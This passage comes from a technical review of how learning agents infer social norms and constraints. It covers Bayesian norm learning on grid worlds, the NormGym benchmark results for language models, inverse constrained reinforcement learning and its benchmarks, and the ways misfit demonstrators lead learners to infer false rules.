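Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan studied how much a newcomer can learn without sanctions. Their agents live on a grid with apple orchards and a river. Agents gain 1 point for each apple and lose 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. Coloured areas mark each agent's territory, and an agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". The norms are explicit rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory, or a farmer's duty to compensate the cleaner with apples.

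The newcomer has a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a 5% probability at the start. It assumes that the other agents share the same norms, know them, and otherwise pursue their own rewards. Each time another agent acts, the newcomer updates its belief in every norm on the list:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{norm})}{P(\text{action}\mid\text{no norm})}$$

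It calculates these probabilities by planning as the other agent would, once with the norm and once without it. The agents are noisily optimal, and an action's value drops by 1 if it breaks a prohibition.

Suppose a newcomer is considering two possible rules, a ban on taking neighbours' apples and a ban on taking any apples. Taking an apple is worth 1 and walking past it is worth 0, ignoring action costs and later apples. With no norm, an agent walks past 27% of the time. Under a ban, the penalty cancels the value of the apple, so the agent walks past 50% of the time. Seeing an agent leave a neighbour's apple therefore multiplies the odds of each ban by $0.5/0.27\approx1.86$. If the agent then eats an apple on its own land, the odds of the wider ban fall by about a third, and the odds of the narrower one stay the same.

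The table compares this with a group that uses sanctions. It assumes that the group marks 99% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of permitted acts.

| What the newcomer sees | Ban on neighbours' apples | Ban on all apples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% | 5% |
| **Without sanctions:** an agent leaves a neighbour's apple | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| It then eats an apple on its own land | 8.9% | 6.3% |
| **With sanctions:** an agent eats a neighbour's apple and gets a mark | 78% | 78% |
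| It then eats an apple on its own land and gets no mark | 78% | 2.4% |

Without sanctions, the newcomer would have to see agents leave a neighbour's apple alone ten times before its belief in the narrower ban passed 95%. With sanctions, it is nearly certain which ban is in force after two events.

The first event in each sequence supports both bans equally, even though one alone would explain it. A learner that considered the two rules together would divide the credit between them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner updates each norm separately, because considering every combination of 68 norms would take far too much computation.

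### What the newcomer learned by watching

In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and adopted any norm whose probability reached 95%. Over 13 runs, it came to believe in most of the five norms the agents followed, but its average confidence that farmers had a duty to pay the cleaner in apples was only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner around the grid to pay, and the newcomer often took their failures as evidence that the duty didn't exist. Sanctions could have corrected this, because punishing a farmer for not paying shows that the group expects payment.

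The newcomer also adopted many norms that nobody was following. After 75 steps, it had found 25% of the real norms, and 47% of the norms it had adopted were real. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of those it had adopted were real. These averages imply that it had adopted roughly 13 norms, about nine of them false. When the group followed only one norm, 6% of the norms the newcomer held at the end were real.

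Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons. Some candidate norms overlap, such as the duties to clean a river that is more than 30% dirty and one that is more than 40% dirty, and a learner that updates each norm separately tends to accept them together. The learner could tell these two apart if it saw a cleaner punished for ignoring a river that was 35% dirty.

The other reason is that agents can obey a prohibition by accident. The newcomer sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that bad. Sanctions wouldn't correct this mistake, since the river never got dirty enough for anyone to break the supposed rule and go unpunished.

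Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer learned most of five norms in 300 steps, which they contrast with the millions of steps that learners without a model of the world need. But the newcomer had a reasonably accurate model of the world and of the other agents, and a short list of possible norms that included the right ones, so the comparison mostly shows how much that information helps.

People seem to reason in a similar way. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019), laypeople inferred norms from behaviour, and a Bayesian model predicted their answers very well. Versions of the model that left out either the agents' desires or the norms could not make accurate inferences.

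Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with novices to see whether norms would survive. A ban on overharvesting apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties tied to a role died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a novice cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. The agents also kept switching between norms, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which gave novices even less to learn from.

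Finally, they put three learners together with no experienced agents. The learners tried out norms they thought might exist, saw one another complying, and became more confident in those norms. Many of the norms they settled on were pointless, including a ban on moving while facing east in about 6 of the 13 runs. The learners' assumption that shared norms existed had made it true. This is useful for coordination, but it means that a newcomer's confidence in a norm isn't always evidence that the norm existed before it arrived.

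### Rules with no purpose

A ban on moving while facing east is what researchers call a "silly rule", a norm with no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Silly rules are useful in experiments because a newcomer can't infer them from the task.

*Silly Rules Improve the Capacity of Agents to Learn Stable Enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) trained agents to gather berries on a grid. One kind of berry poisoned them after a delay. In some groups, eating it left a visible mark on the agent, and the others earned a reward for punishing any marked agent. In other groups, a harmless berry was also taboo.

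The agents became skilled at punishing before they learned to avoid the taboo berries, which makes sense because an agent can't learn from punishments that others don't yet deliver. The additional taboo led to more violations early on, but violations then fell faster and reached a lower level, and the agents became consistently better at avoiding the poison. Köster and colleagues think the extra violations gave everyone more practice. The group's total reward improved only in the middle of training, probably because enforcing a useless rule also reduces reward.

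These agents learned by trial and error which behaviour brought rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that they inferred a rule they could apply elsewhere. Li and colleagues built a test, NormGym, that addresses this question directly.

### Fifty rules and a newcomer

NormGym's newcomers are mostly large language models, whose training data includes text about ordinary social norms. Li and colleagues therefore made up 50 arbitrary norms, in four families, so that a model couldn't pass by recalling how people usually behave in a café.

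| Family | Number of norms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on two turns in a row |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue must go one step right from the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right |

The newcomer joins a simulated café with several other agents, each with its own errands. Programs that know the norm control most of these agents, but one agent ignores it, so the newcomer sees sanctions. For 200 steps, the newcomer runs errands such as ordering at the counter and leaving by a given door. It earns 10 points for each goal, loses 0.1 per step, and loses 20 for each violation. One violation cancels the reward for a two-part errand, so breaking the norm to save time is never worthwhile. At every step, a language model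 also writes its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

During testing, the model can no longer revise its written guess. It plays three episodes in the café with new starting positions and goals, then three in another layout, such as a bank or a library. Li and colleagues arranged every test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. For example, if the bottom door is forbidden, they send the newcomer to a seat beside that door and then tell the newcomer to leave. A planning program that didn't know the norms completed every task but broke the norm every time.

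The table shows joint success, the share of episodes in which the newcomer finished its whole task without a violation. The figures for each family come from the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
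| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller models with openly available weights managed 3.3% at most in the café.

The last row of the table is the control, in which Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm. Its joint success in the café rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. They didn't run this control on Claude Opus 5, which finished 95.7% of its tasks but broke the norm in many of them.

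The ranking of the top two models is less certain than it looks, because the 11-point gap between them could be partly luck. Each model had one learning period per norm, and all the tests on that norm used the same written guess, so each figure reflects 50 separate attempts at learning rather than 150.

Models mostly carried over what they had learned to the new layout. The largest drops were GPT-5.6 Sol's on access norms, from 69.4% to 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on coordination norms, from 37.5% to 14.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on procedure norms rose from 45.5% to 57.6%. To follow a rule about a door or a seating area, a model has to find the matching place on the new map, whereas a rule about taking turns applies unchanged in any building. That may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on access norms and better on procedure norms, but Claude Opus 5 scored 69.4% on access norms in both settings.

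### How well did people do?

Li and colleagues report joint success of 88.0% for people, counting only the best attempt on each norm rather than the average. They gave each of 50 participants two norms, drawn from a random 25 of the 50 norms, which makes 100 attempts, or about four per norm. The 88.0% therefore means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 norms.

The best of four attempts can be far better than a typical one. If every attempt had the same 41% chance of success, the best-of-four figure would be 88%. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the average person did better or worse than Claude Opus 5. Li and colleagues say they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks, and the best attempt is a reasonable measure of that.

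### Networks trained on one café

Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which don't use language, on a million steps in the café. They trained a separate network from scratch for each norm, using rewards and penalties. One version took the map as a plain list of numbers, and the other used convolutional layers, which are better at picking up spatial patterns.

On access norms, the two versions reached joint success of 33.3% and 44.4% in the café, but both fell to 8.3% in new layouts. The networks had learned some routes through the café that followed the norm, but this behaviour did not transfer because those routes were useless in a bank.

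The norm doesn't account for the whole drop, however. When Li and colleagues removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the first version scored 100% for finishing tasks in the café and 23.7% elsewhere. These networks hadn't learned to navigate an unfamiliar building, so their performance there could hardly have shown that they had learned its rules.

Across all 50 norms, the networks learned very little from the penalties. Joint success in the café was 8.0% and 12.7% with the penalties, compared with 6.7% and 8.7% without them. Task success fell from nearly 100% to 10.7% and 16.0% because the networks had learned to stand still. They waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the test episodes they waited the whole time. The Pac-Man agent behaved in much the same way when avoiding violations took strict priority over points.

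People generalise more selectively. In *Feature-based Joint Planning and Norm Learning in Collaborative Games* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2016), pairs of people passed each other on one grid for ten rounds, then on a grid with a different layout. They had no sanctions to learn from, only a shared bonus for reaching their goals at the same moment. Their habits from the first grid influenced their choices on the second. A pair might have understood its habit as "pass above my goal", "pass above the entrance" or "pass above my partner", and each description predicts different choices in the new layout. A mixture of 79% goals, 21% entrances and 0% partners fitted their choices best. People therefore seem to have used fixed landmarks to carry over even a convention about avoiding another person, though Ho and colleagues compared only these three descriptions.

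### Do the models learn from other agents' mistakes?

A second language model scored each written guess against the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Their guesses improved most after their own violations, less after seeing another agent's violation, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. Most human participants instead reported learning from watching others, or from both watching others and their own violations.

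In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must keep a minimum distance from members of other groups. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times without being sanctioned. Each case was strong evidence against the rule, but the model abandoned it only after it was sanctioned itself.

Part of this difference may come from how the test presents the evidence. In the published prompts, the model gets a written note about its own sanctions, and its memory holds the last ten steps plus up to five older steps on which it broke the norm. Another agent's red X appears only in the picture, for a single step, and enters the model's memory only if the model writes about it in its reasoning or its guess. A fairer comparison would record everyone's sanctions in the same way. The prompts can't fully explain the 173 ignored moves, though, because the model could have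 seen new counterexamples at almost every step.

### Did successful models know the rule?

A newcomer could pass the tests by copying everyone else, without knowing which habits are compulsory. To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after every step. Nobody was sanctioned for acting differently.

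GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms, and it never named the habit as the norm. It did worse on two norms about forbidden doors. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a system for queueing and giving way and missed the rule about the door. Li and colleagues conclude that imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success, and the six perfect scores support that conclusion. The two lower scores are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues selected norms on which the model had already scored perfectly, so some scores might have dropped on a second attempt even without the distraction.

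Unlike a learner restricted to recorded demonstrations, a newcomer in this test can also check whether a behaviour is compulsory. If everyone pauses after every step, watching them will never show whether they have to, but the newcomer can skip a pause and see whether a red X appears.

The written guesses suggest that a model can pass the test without knowing the rule. Li and colleagues split each model's final guesses into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol classify them. Of Claude Opus 5's rules, 43% were inventions that the true norm didn't imply, and 29% repeated the task instructions. Only a small share were correct or partly correct, compared with 34% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though Claude Opus 5 had the higher joint success.

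In one case the norm required a queue that bent to the left. Claude Opus 5 described the queue correctly but also invented a required exit route and several forbidden areas. These additions probably did little harm to its performance, because an agent that avoids a few permitted cells can usually still finish its task. Extra bans lower joint success only when they block the task, so this measure can't distinguish a model that recovered the rule from one that inferred something much stricter. The percentages also deserve some caution, because the model used as the classifier was one of the models tested, and a model that writes long lists will have a lower share of correct rules even when it has found the right one.

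### Can training fix this?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained a separate copy for each family and tried four exercises: picking the norm from a list, choosing a good permitted move, judging whether another agent's move broke the norm, and a mixture of choosing and judging.

The mixture worked best, raising joint success on new norms in the café from 0.0% to 13.7%. With three tests per norm, that is 7 of 51 episodes. The other exercises produced at most two successes.

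The models got much better at the exercises. Accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4% to 79.9% after training on judging alone, yet that model still had no joint successes. After training, the models' written guesses still barely changed when other agents broke the norm or drew sanctions. In the mixed exercise, the reward depended on the moves and judgements, not on whether the written guess was right, so the model had little direct incentive to improve its guesses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only a relatively small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

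They also note that NormGym is simpler than a real community. The norm never changes, the other agents follow scripts, and every sanction is public and immediate. Real groups may have several norms that change over time, and their members may give inconsistent feedback. Inconsistent sanctions would make the inference much slower. In the apple example, where the group marked 99% of violations, the missing mark alone divided the odds of the wider ban by 99. If the group marked only half of them, it would divide the odds by about two.

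## What happens without the designer's features, tables and ideal demonstrators?

Most of the grid learners could list every state and action in a table, had a feature that recorded the forbidden act, and learned from demonstrators who behaved as the learners assumed. Each of these advantages may hide a weakness in the method.

### A neural network in place of the table

Scobee and Sastry's learner compares every cell, move and feature as a possible ban, so it can't handle a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. It also needs a model of how the world responds to each action. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) removed both limitations. Gaurav and colleagues later used its method, ICRL, as a baseline. The learner is still given the task reward, but a neural network $\zeta$ replaces the list of bans. The network gives each state-action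 pair a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and a path's score is the product of the numbers for its steps.

Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its paths' scores high. Then the network's weights move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\log\zeta(\text{demonstration}_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\left[\nabla\log\zeta(\text{path})\right]$$

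which raises the scores of the demonstrations and lowers the scores of the agent's own paths. An extra term pulls all the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

A path's score is the product of its steps' scores, so small shortfalls add up. If the network scores each of 1,000 harmless steps at 0.999, the whole path scores only 0.37. No path ever scores exactly 1, so Anwar and colleagues allow the agent a small shortfall, because otherwise no behaviour would be permitted.

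One of their tests was LapGridWorld, a grid where the agent should drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points whenever it enters a tile with a dollar sign. An agent given only this reward steps back and forth onto one of these tiles and earns more than a demonstrator who does laps. The other tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, whose states have 18 and 113 numbers. Running backwards is easier for both robots, but the rule forbade going more than 3 units behind the origin.

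In all three tests, ICRL earned about as much reward as the demonstrators and followed the rule about as well. GAIL-Constraint, which adds $\log\zeta$ to the task reward, did equally well. A plain classifier, trained to distinguish the demonstrations from the paths of an agent that wasn't given the rule, did much worse. Anwar and colleagues reported only rewards and violations, so these results show a match in behaviour. LapGridWorld is small enough that they could also have compared the network's output for every move with the intended rule.

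### Moving the rule to another robot

They also tested whether the rule learned from the Ant would transfer to two other agents, an Ant with two disabled legs and a simple "Point" robot. The Point robot had a different task, circling the origin at a distance of 10 units. About 40% of that circle lies in the zone forbidden to the Ant, so the robot had a strong incentive to break the rule.

Only the agents that used ICRL's rule performed as well as an expert. Agents that used the rules learned by GAIL-Constraint and the classifier never entered the forbidden zone, but they earned less reward than agents with no rule. Anwar and colleagues conclude that both rules forbade too much. GAIL-Constraint had matched ICRL on the original robots, so testing only on those robots would not have revealed the problem.

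The Point robot has no legs, so a network that had learned from the Ant's joints would not have worked on it. The team therefore retrained the network on the Ant's horizontal and vertical position alone. This made the transfer possible, but it also built in the information that the rule was about location, so the experiment removed the table but restored part of the designer's help with features.

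### Back to a 7-by-7 grid

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) compared four learners on five simulated robots and a highway-driving task. They tested a version each of the classifier, GAIL-Constraint and ICRL, along with their own method, VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the agent broke the rule at least once.

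| Task | Classifier | GAIL-Constraint | ICRL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 47 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 58 | 100 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 84 | 42 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 33 | 14 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 33 | 19 | 41 | 31 |

No method was reliable across the tasks. GAIL-Constraint had the lowest violation rates on the highway, but its car earned a negative reward and left the road much more often than the other methods' cars.

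ICRL's 40% on Half-Cheetah may be consistent with the earlier success, because the two teams counted violations differently. Anwar and colleagues measured violations per step, while Liu and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if it contained any violation. A Half-Cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot with an independent 0.05% chance of a violation at each step would break the rule in 39% of episodes.

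Liu and colleagues also tested the learners on four 7-by-7 grids, where they could draw the inferred bans beside the true ones. The classifier, ICRL and VICRL all produced agents that behaved much like the expert, but their inferred bans differed greatly from the true ones and usually covered too many cells. The rewards and violation rates from the robot experiments could not have revealed this failure. ICRL and VICRL included a term that discourages large sets of bans, but it had little effect. The team shows these results as maps and doesn't count the wrong cells, so we can't tell how much worse one method was than another.

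The benchmark also favours rules that are easy to detect. The team chose the robots' boundaries by experiment so that an agent unaware of the rule would tend to break it, and an agent aware of it would usually have to give up reward. The demonstrators can obey the ban on moving up and to the left without losing any reward, so a rule like that would not have been selected.

For the highway, the team considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second but chose 40 (144 km/h), because many recorded cars were already exceeding the lower limits when an episode began. They also tried a minimum gap of 60 metres, but even an agent that knew the rule learned to drive off the road to keep its distance, so they settled on 20 metres. These choices make the test workable but leave out the awkward rules that a learner might meet in practice.

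### Can ordinary IRL do the same job?

ICRL adjusts three things: the agent's policy, the learned cost $c$ of each action, and a multiplier $\lambda$ that makes the cost large enough to keep the agent within its budget. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proved in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the multiplier is redundant for a broad class of cost functions. The agent maximises $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the task reward. If the learner may multiply any candidate cost by any positive number, it can double $c$ instead of doubling $\lambda$. The problem then reduces to ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

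The experiments used the benchmark's five robots, with five training runs per robot. A basic version of IRL broke the rules less often than ICRL and earned at least as much reward overall. An improved version also earned significantly more reward. The most useful improvement was a term that pushes the learned cost towards zero wherever the demonstrators went.

This is good evidence that ordinary IRL can compete on these tasks, but it doesn't show that simplifying the method caused the gains. The new version used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the older one. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt ICRL with the newer algorithm, it performed poorly, so they couldn't make a clean comparison. They acknowledge that they can't conclude IRL is better in every case.

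The theorem seems to conflict with Yue and colleagues' experiments, in which agents with learned reward corrections broke the rule after the goal reward rose. Hugessen and colleagues answer this by learning the cost with IRL but using it as a constraint on the new task, with a new multiplier. In the earlier example, the shortcut was worth 10, and a learned penalty of 1.5 no longer stopped the agent from taking it once the detour was worth only 8. If the agent must instead keep its cost near zero, the multiplier on that penalty rises above 4/3 and the agent takes the detour.

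This solution depends on the learned costs of permitted actions being almost exactly zero. If the detour has a cost of 0.2 and the budget is 0.1, neither route is allowed. Hugessen and colleagues argue that nothing is lost in transfer, but their main experiments don't test this claim. Yue and colleagues' gridworlds would be good for testing it because the true rules are known.

### Learning several norms at once

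In *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Peschl also starts with a narrow goal and has a neural-network agent learn the accompanying norms. The algorithm uses adversarial training, as adversarial IRL does.

*MORAL* (2022) extends the problem to several experts who demonstrate different norms. Most earlier methods learned a single reward, which makes it hard to trade off the experts' norms. *MORAL* aims for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. It keeps a probability distribution over the weight of each objective and learns from both demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of behaviours.

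A comparison can reveal a trade-off that neither group of experts demonstrated. Suppose one group keeps off the grass and another helps strangers. One route crosses the grass once and helps two strangers, and the other does neither. Someone who prefers the second route must put more than twice as much weight on staying off the grass as on helping one stranger. This assumes that the answer is free of error and that each learned reward contains only the intended norm. If the grass-avoiders were also in a hurry, their reward could include a preference for speed, just as the Pac-Man "constraint" reward included winning.

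In a weighted sum, enough strangers would justify crossing any lawn, so the method searches for a good balance between norms rather than recovering what each one forbids.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods also do without tables, but they usually still rely on other help. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a classifier to separate the states an expert visits from those a reward-maximising agent visits. It assumes a known reward, as ICRL did. Zhang and colleagues applied their 2026 method to a simulated quadcopter and a swimming robot, which had to reach goals without collisions. As in Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment, the learner had to infer a physical obstacle rather than a norm.

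Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, train an agent to imitate experts who follow several types of constraint. They report that the learned policies follow the constraints and can generalise. The aim is correct behaviour, so matching the experts' behaviour would count as success even if nobody could say which rule the agent had learned.

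*ILCL* (2025) has a stronger design for testing transfer, because testing in many new environments makes it harder to succeed by memorising a route. It learns logical constraints from demonstrations of rules about time, then applies them in new, randomly generated environments for each of three tasks. A new agent trains in each environment and makes 1,000 trips with varying starts or goals. A trip counts as a violation if the agent breaks the true rule at any step. The comparison includes ICRL and several IRL methods, which get extra features to help them learn the task reward.

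### When the learner has no term for the violation

The Pac-Man learner had a feature for the number of ghosts eaten. If it had features only for dots, capsules, wins and losses, it might infer that capsules are forbidden. Ordinary players eat capsules so that they can eat ghosts, so demonstrators who spare the ghosts have less reason to eat capsules and would eat few.

| Situation | Rule against eating ghosts | Rule against eating capsules |
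|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man can win without a capsule | He eats neither | He eats neither |
| A capsule blocks the only way to the last dots | He eats it and spares the ghosts | He can't finish |
| A dangerous ghost corners him beside a capsule | He may eat it to escape | He has to leave it |
| The game starts with scared ghosts | He leaves them alone | He may eat them all |

In the first situation, the two rules lead to the same behaviour. In the next two, the substitute rule is too strict, and in the last it fails to prevent the forbidden act.

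The TU Wien experiments show how misleading the substitute could be in an ordinary maze. When Neufeld and colleagues banned the cells that held capsules, Pac-Man ate no ghosts but rarely won, so the ban would have looked perfect to anyone who counted only eaten ghosts.

Adding the right feature doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the learner has features for both capsules and ghosts, and its model predicts that ordinary players eat a capsule in 90% of games and a ghost in 80%. The demonstrators eat neither. For Scobee and Sastry's greedy learner, banning capsules lowers the divergence by $-\ln(0.1)\approx2.3$, while banning ghosts lowers it by only $-\ln(0.2)\approx1.6$, so the learner bans capsules. Its model then contains no games in which Pac-Man eats a ghost, and also banning ghosts, which is the true rule, wouldn't lower the divergence any further.

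This can happen whenever a violation requires some other act. Every path that includes the violation also includes that act, so banning the act always explains at least as much as banning the violation. The greedy learner avoids the mistake only if some demonstrator performs the act without breaking the rule. One game in which Pac-Man eats a capsule but no ghosts would be enough.

If the ghost feature is missing, a learner that infers penalties may keep penalizing capsules even when the data include games in which demonstrators eat them. Suppose the demonstrators eat a capsule in 10% of games instead of the expected 90%. If we treat this as one yes-or-no choice per game, the maximum-entropy model fits the data with a capsule penalty of $\ln 81\approx4.4$. More games would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

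Neural networks can have the same problem. A Half-Cheetah that always runs forward never goes far behind the origin and rarely moves backwards. A network given both position and velocity could therefore match the demonstrations just as well by forbidding backward running. A tester could distinguish this rule from the true one by placing the robot 10 units ahead of the origin and having it return, which only the true rule allows. Liu and colleagues plotted VICRL's learned cost against the robot's position, which can show whether the cost rises near the true boundary but not whether it also depends on velocity.

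The same test can be run on a grid with only two maps. Every forbidden cell is blue on the first map, while on the second some blue cells are permitted and some forbidden cells are green. The rule the learner applies to the second map would show whether it had learned to avoid the colour or had learned the real reason the cells are forbidden.

### Demonstrators who don't fit the model

The benchmark's demonstrators learned the true rule with a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO-Lagrange. The classifier and ICRL used the same algorithm to work out how an agent would behave under their inferred rules. The team normally discarded any demonstration that broke the true rule. This setup makes it easier to compare methods, but a learner may do worse with demonstrators who plan differently.

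Demonstrators can cause trouble just by being more consistent than the learner expects. In the earlier world with three routes that cost 2, 3 and 4, but with all the rules removed, the learner expects 67% of agents to take the short route, 24% the middle and 9% the long one. If the demonstrators are three times as consistent as it assumes, 95% of them take the short route, and there is a 60% chance that ten in a row do so.

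After seeing ten such trips, Scobee and Sastry's learner bans the middle route, which lowers the divergence by 0.28, and then the long route, which lowers it by another 0.13. Both reductions exceed the threshold of 0.1, so the learner infers two rules in a world that has none. If the demonstrators were as inconsistent as the learner assumes, all ten would take the short route less than 2% of the time. With perfect optimisers, the learner would make both mistakes every time, and more demonstrations would not help.

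A designer could reduce this risk by watching the demonstrators on a task known to have no rule. Scobee and Sastry got such a baseline from the walks without the obstacle, and it also reflected how consistently people took short routes.

A learner can also infer a false rule if it assumes the wrong discount factor for the demonstrator. Suppose one goal is worth 1 and is two steps away, while another is worth 2 and is eight steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, the near goal's discounted value is 0.64 and the far goal's is 0.34, so the demonstrator takes the near one. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.95 calculates values of 0.90 and 1.33, and predicts that 60% of noisily optimal agents will choose the far goal. When none do, it may wrongly infer that a cell on the way there is forbidden.

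Liu and colleagues did test one kind of imperfect demonstrator, adding random actions until 20%, 50% or 80% of the Half-Cheetah demonstrations contained a violation. The trained agents generally violated the rule more often and earned less reward. Performance fell most with GAIL-Constraint and the classifier. ICRL was the most robust, although it also did much worse at 80%. Hugessen and colleagues later ran ICRL and their improved IRL method on these datasets, and agents trained with either method almost never broke the rule.

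A learner could behave better than demonstrators who broke the rule in 80% of episodes because violations may have been rare within each episode. An episode has 1,000 steps, so if violations were independent, breaking the rule on only 0.16% of steps would produce that figure. A network can treat such rare steps as exceptions, which Scobee and Sastry's greedy learner can't do. The result doesn't show how the methods would cope with demonstrators who regularly and deliberately break the rule.

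### Demonstrators who are still learning

A demonstrator may also improve while the learner watches. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer in this case. They prove several theorems but run no experiments.

The first case is a demonstrator with "no regret", meaning that its average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. If the demonstrator faces the same choice repeatedly, with rewards between 0 and 1, an observer that copies its previous action loses at most 1 more in total than the demonstrator does. The observer can therefore learn to act well in the same situation.

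However, it can't generally learn the full reward. A demonstrator who always chooses the first of several actions is behaving optimally if all the actions are equally good, and also if all but the first are worthless. More observations can't distinguish these cases. An observer may therefore learn to take the detour without finding out whether a norm forbids the shortcut or the shortcut is just no better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only the best action may be of little use in a different environment.

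The second kind of demonstrator is noisily optimal and gradually corrects its estimate of the reward. How often it chooses a worse action reveals how bad that action is. The observer records the share $p(a)$ of choices that went to each action and estimates the reward as

$$R(a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a)-\text{average of }\ln p\text{ over all actions}\right)$$

up to a constant. Here $\beta$ measures how consistently the demonstrator chooses better actions, and the observer has to know it. If the demonstrator learns quickly enough, its early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the record, and the observer's average error falls towards zero.

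The guarantee applies only after the demonstrator has tried every action at least once, so it doesn't cover a strict ban that the demonstrator already knows and never breaks. The bound on the error also grows as the rarest action becomes less likely.

A learner may also mistake a ban for a fixed penalty when it observes a newcomer learning the rule through sanctions. Suppose the shortcut lowers the task reward by 2 and the detour lowers it by 3. The newcomer takes the shortcut on five of its first ten trips, gets punished each time, and never takes it again. A learner that pools all the trips and assumes a fixed penalty would estimate that penalty at 3.9 after 100 trips, 6.3 after 1,000 and 8.6 after 10,000. Even after 10,000 trips, it would expect the newcomer to take the shortcut if the detour lowered the reward by 10 more than the shortcut did. A learner that ignored the first ten trips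 would see no violations and could infer a ban, but it would need to know when the newcomer had learned the rule.

A learner can also mistake a demonstrator's ignorance for obedience. A demonstrator that hasn't discovered a permitted shortcut will keep taking the long way round. A learner that knows the whole map may conclude that the shortcut is forbidden, because an agent that knew about a permitted shortcut would use it more often.

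Researchers could easily test for both errors on a small grid. They could train an ordinary reinforcement learner on two copies of a map, one with a ban on the shortcut and one without, and record every trip from the first. They could then run a constraint learner on the early trips, the late trips and the full record, and count the real bans it missed and the false ones it inferred in each.
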